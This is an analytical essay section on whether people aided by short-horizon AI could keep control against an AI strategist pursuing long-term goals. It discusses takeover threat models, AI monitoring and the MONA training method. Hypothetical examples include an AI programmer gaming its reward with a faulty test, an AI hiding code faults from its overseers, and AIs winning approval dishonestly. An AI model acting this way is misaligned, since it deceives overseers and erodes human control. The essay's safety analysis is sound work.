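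## Could people aided by AI match an AI strategist?

Most of the agents in these tests ran their businesses alone. A company could instead keep a person in charge and use the same models for analysis, programming and advertising. Barak and Edelman think this option matters for judging whether an AI could take control of the world, because people facing an AI strategist would have AI tools of their own.

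### Two companies

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. They expect the AI-run firm to have only a small advantage, if any.

In the first firm, the AI advisers simulate the effects of decisions and make suggestions. They must explain how each suggestion would improve something the chief executive can measure, such as revenue. The chief executive then decides and judges the results. In the second firm, the AI chooses a whole long-term strategy, which may have no short explanation and may work only if the company keeps following it.

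To take control, an AI with long-term goals would have to overpower future people aided by powerful AI systems with short-term goals. Barak and Edelman infer that this could happen only if AIs with long-term goals were far more useful than any others in several important fields.

They doubt this partly because they expect most of AI's value to come from short-term work. They also think developers may be able to extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system. Finally, checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so an AI could explain its reasoning to people who could never have produced it. For example, quantum mechanics took scientists a long time to discover, but undergraduates can learn it.

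### What has happened since 2022

The expectation about short-term work has proved fairly accurate. AI's greatest successes in 2026 were in mathematics and software, where people can check the work when they receive it, while most AI-run businesses lost money.

But AI can now complete much longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, could complete about half of those that take 12 hours, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, leading models could finish tasks that take a person about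 a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months.

If that rate continued, in about 20 months AI would be completing tasks that take a person a working year. This would not contradict Barak and Edelman, because their distinction depends mainly on how people can judge the work. People can test a program on the day it is finished, even if it took a year to write, but they would have to wait years to see whether a ten-year company strategy worked.

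Models still do worse on tasks without a checkable answer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents can complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but the company says people remain central to AI development.

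Agents that keep running for weeks or months have also become more common. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that act without direct supervision. They are inactive most of the time. When an event or a timer wakes them, they do a piece of work and save information for the next time. The cost of long tasks is falling especially fast. Claude Opus 5.5 solved tasks on one long coding test for 78% less than Opus 5, compared with 40% less on ordinary work.

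Agents that order office supplies for a year make the extraction argument look less important, though they are not strategists. Barak and Edelman's example of extraction is the chess program Stockfish, which borrowed ideas from DeepMind's AlphaZero and now beats programs of that type. Borrowing ideas is different from extracting a working part, and developers have seldom needed to do either because they can give a general model a short task.

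A model used for short-term work can also do long-running work. According to Anthropic, an always-on agent uses the same basic loop as other agents, with additions such as timers, memory and a list of incoming events. A company that uses a model for short-term work therefore does not make it hard for someone else to use the same model for long-term plans.

The argument about checking is strong for mathematics but much weaker for strategy. An explanation can help a chief executive follow the logic of a plan, but it can't show whether a rival will respond as the plan assumes. Undergraduates can trust quantum mechanics because experiments have confirmed it many times, but nobody can confirm a new company strategy that way.

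### Keeping AI to short horizons

Barak and Edelman recommend putting more effort into building AI systems that are just as powerful but restricted to short horizons. Such systems could monitor other AIs and help people write software with mathematically proven security, which would also protect against human attackers.

They argue that training on short tasks gives an AI little reason to develop long-term goals. Their example is an AI programmer that gets a reward when its code passes a set of tests and later starts writing the tests too. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score now and get high scores on every later task. But its training scored each task separately, so it never learned to make that kind of sacrifice. Similarly, a language model could make its own text very easy to predict by repeating "blah" forever. GPT-3 doesn't, because its training rewarded it for predicting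 one word at a time in text that people wrote.

A short-horizon AI could still help with a long-term goal. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs*, imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. The AI suggests a plan and then each next step, aiming only to have the person approve its latest suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps, the AI's best way to win approval is to suggest steps that lead to the money. If the AI can win approval for bad steps, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but fail, which are less dangerous than plans for an AI takeover.

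Researchers have since developed a similar training method, called MONA. David Lindner explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025) that MONA rewards each of an agent's actions according to an overseer's judgement of its long-term effects, without waiting for the outcome. This removes the incentive to set up a trick over several steps, such as tampering with the reward signal, but the agent may still try to win approval dishonestly within a single step.

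Carlsmith acknowledges several reasons why short horizons might not be enough. Some necessary tasks may be too hard for people to check, and developers may not be able to control which goals an AI acquires. Someone could turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one. Companies might also lose to rivals that trained their AIs directly for long-term results, and a company that wants high profits next year has an obvious reason to train them this way.

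Developers might even lengthen an AI's planning horizon by accident. Suppose a company rewards its AI programmer for good user reports in the first hour, and the AI learns to hide faults for an hour. Months later, the company discovers the faults and trains the AI not to produce them. The AI might learn to write better code, or it might learn to hide faults for longer than the company checks for them. In the second case, the company has trained the AI to plan months ahead.

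Barak and Edelman admit that short-term training could accidentally produce long-term goals, but they think preventing this would be easier than giving a long-term AI the right goals. That seems plausible for a system that does one task and stops, but less plausible for an always-on agent whose owner judges it by the whole year's results.

### The case against keeping a person in charge

Chess shows how a human partner can become unnecessary. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and computers consistently beat computers playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared and computers became much stronger, presumably because the human members would add nothing.

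A calculation shows how this could happen in a company. Suppose an AI picks the better of two plans 90% of the time, a chief executive picks it 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 34 of every 100 decisions, and the AI will be right in 27 of those. If the executive overrules the AI in half of the disagreements at random, the company's success rate falls from 90% to 80%. The executive improves on the AI only if correct overrulings outnumber mistaken ones, which is hard when the AI is right in about four of every five disagreements. If the AI were right 72% of the time, the two would be almost equally reliable when they disagreed, and a little knowledge the AI lacks could make the executive useful.

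The venture tournament gave a similar result, since averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's made it worse. But both players in chess see the whole board, whereas a chief executive may know things the AI doesn't, such as whether a partner can be trusted.

People may also have to choose between trusting plans they can't check and giving them up. How much they lose by giving them up depends on how much better the best plan is than the others. Suppose an AI finds ten plans, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and people can check only six of them. On average, the best of the ten will be worth 91 and the best of the six 86, so people lose only 5 by limiting themselves to plans they can check. But if just one of the ten plans would work, they lose 40% of the expected value. They also lose more if the best plans tend to be the hardest to explain, though Barak and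 Edelman doubt that they are.

Human approval takes time too. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) considers a future in which AI models guide national governments and mostly compete against other models. The models make dozens of moves a day in search of an advantage, and everything happens so fast that leaders become afraid to take back control.

To explore this, Mazarr gave strategic scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and had them react to one another's moves. Even when the models identified the risk of escalation, their exchanges could still move towards conflict. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because it came from only a few scenarios and models.

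If an opponent made a move every 40 minutes, a cabinet that needed two hours to approve each reply would soon be far behind. The cabinet could approve general limits in advance and let its AI act within them, but those limits might not fit an unforeseen situation.

Speed matters most in areas such as hacking, financial trading and military crises. It matters much less when a company builds a factory or a government negotiates an alliance, because the other people involved also need time. In a crisis, requiring slow human approval could make war less likely if both governments insisted on it. But a government that slowed down alone would take a risk, so each side has a reason to hand more decisions to AI than it would like.

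### Copying the AI's strategy

If AI strategists find better strategies, people might be able to use them too. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. An extra move never hurts a player in these games, so the first player would also always win. The two players can't both win, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

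Applied to AI, the idea is that whatever one side can do with AI, the other can also do, in proportion to its resources. People don't need to see the opposing AI's plan if their own AI can find an equally good one.

This requires people to have AI that is about as capable as their rival's and that acts in their interests. They might tell it to make money and keep them in control of the company, and leave the details to it. People who accept only plans they can check couldn't copy a rival's plan that was too hard for them to check. The argument therefore supports a human owner with an AI strategist better than it supports Barak and Edelman's human strategist with short-term tools.

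Copying can fail in other ways even if both sides have equally good AI. A secret first strike might leave the victims unable to respond. People may make mistaken choices that a loyal AI defers to, or give their resources to an AI that does not share their goals. Christiano also notes that a majority can't always use the same alliances as a minority.

The two sides may also have different amounts to lose. Suppose people and an AI both claim the same resource, and a disaster follows if neither gives way. People value winning at 10, giving way at 6 and the disaster at 0. The AI values winning at 10 and everything else at 0, so it loses nothing by refusing to give way. If people know this, they do best to give way and get 6 instead of 0. They could also threaten not to give way, but their threat would be less believable because they have more to lose. The proof about noughts and crosses doesn't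 cover such cases, because in that game one player's loss is always the other's gain.

### Does AI help managers make better strategies?

*Beyond Black Boxes* reports the best controlled evidence on people aided by AI, a randomised trial of a system called Aristotle. In December 2024, 976 managers from the United States and Britain each planned a profitable technology company that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Each manager wrote a plan of at least 250 words alone, then revised it.

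The researchers randomly assigned the managers to revise alone, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, or with a simplified version of Aristotle. Aristotle also used GPT-4o but sent each question to one of two assistants. One proposed theories of how the company could succeed, and the other explained and coached. Two experts then rated every plan from 1 to 5 without knowing how the manager had produced it.

The table shows how much more each group's results rose than those of similar managers who revised alone. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

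| Managers | Help | Expert rating of the plan | Manager's own estimate of its chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 976 | GPT-4o | +0.26\* | +1.7 points |
| All 976 | Aristotle | −0.03 | +3.3 points\* |
| 184 with ten or more years in management | GPT-4o | +0.20 | +0.8 points |
| 184 with ten or more years in management | Aristotle | +0.42\* | +4.0 points |
| 113 with PhDs | GPT-4o | +0.55 | +4.7 points\* |
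| 113 with PhDs | Aristotle | +0.16 | +8.4 points\* |

Ordinary GPT-4o improved managers' plans slightly. Aristotle made managers more optimistic but did not improve their plans on average, a pattern most noticeable among those with PhDs. A company choosing between the two by how confident its managers felt would have picked the wrong one.

Experienced managers' confidence rose by 0.39 on a seven-point scale when they used Aristotle, more than the average for all its users. The researchers nevertheless conclude that Aristotle helped these managers without inflating their confidence. Perhaps their better plans justified the increase, but the improvement in their plans is itself uncertain. The researchers tested many outcomes in several groups, so one result of that strength could easily be due to chance.

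Many managers soon handed control to the AI. Those who used an AI sent it about two messages on average, and 39% sent one. Of the people who sent one message, 39% asked the AI to do the whole task. Of the PhD holders using Aristotle, 64% asked a single question. Barak and Edelman's human chief executive is supposed to evaluate the advice, but a person in that job might do little more than pass it on.

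People can also trust AI too little. *Beyond Black Boxes* cites research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make small mistakes, even when their own judgement was worse. They were much more willing to use it when they could adjust its answers slightly. The paper also cites a study by Boussioux and colleagues, which found that working with AI made people's solutions to creative problems higher in quality but not more original.

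The Aristotle trial does not show which of the two firms would win, because no AI wrote a plan entirely on its own. It also used a model that is now more than two years old, and nobody carried out the plans. It does show that people don't become good at using an AI adviser just by being given one. A better test would give the same task to people alone, people with AI and AI alone, and then follow the resulting businesses for several years.

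### Better strategy against greater resources

Even if an AI is the better strategist, the human side may start with far more resources. Gooen, who raised the laptop objection in the discussion of *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, expected early AI strategists to have only a limited advantage over people.

Suppose human-led companies grow by 10% a year, and an AI-run company starts smaller but grows faster because its strategy is better. How long it takes to catch up depends on how much smaller it starts and how much faster it grows.

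| AI-run company's yearly growth | Time to catch a rival 10 times its size | Time to catch a rival 100 times its size |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 52 years | 104 years |
| 30% | 14 years | 28 years |
| 100% | 4 years | 8 years |

With a modest advantage, the AI would need decades to catch up with its rivals, and they could improve in that time. If they also learned to grow by 30% a year after two years, the AI would have gained only about 40% on them. An AI that started at a hundredth of their size would then be at about 1.4% of it. How quickly people can copy the AI may therefore matter more than how good its first strategy is.

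Gooen's view is convincing for an AI that has to build up its own resources, but less so for one that can gain control of other people's by winning allies, breaking into computer networks or persuading a government to rely on it. A single bad decision can also matter more than years of growth, as Germany's decision to launch its 1917 submarine campaign did.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that battles and elections are probably too complex for anyone, however intelligent, to understand and control perfectly. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could plan a takeover as reliably as a computer wins at chess. But the AI would only need to do better than its human opponents, who would face the same uncertainty even with AI to help them.
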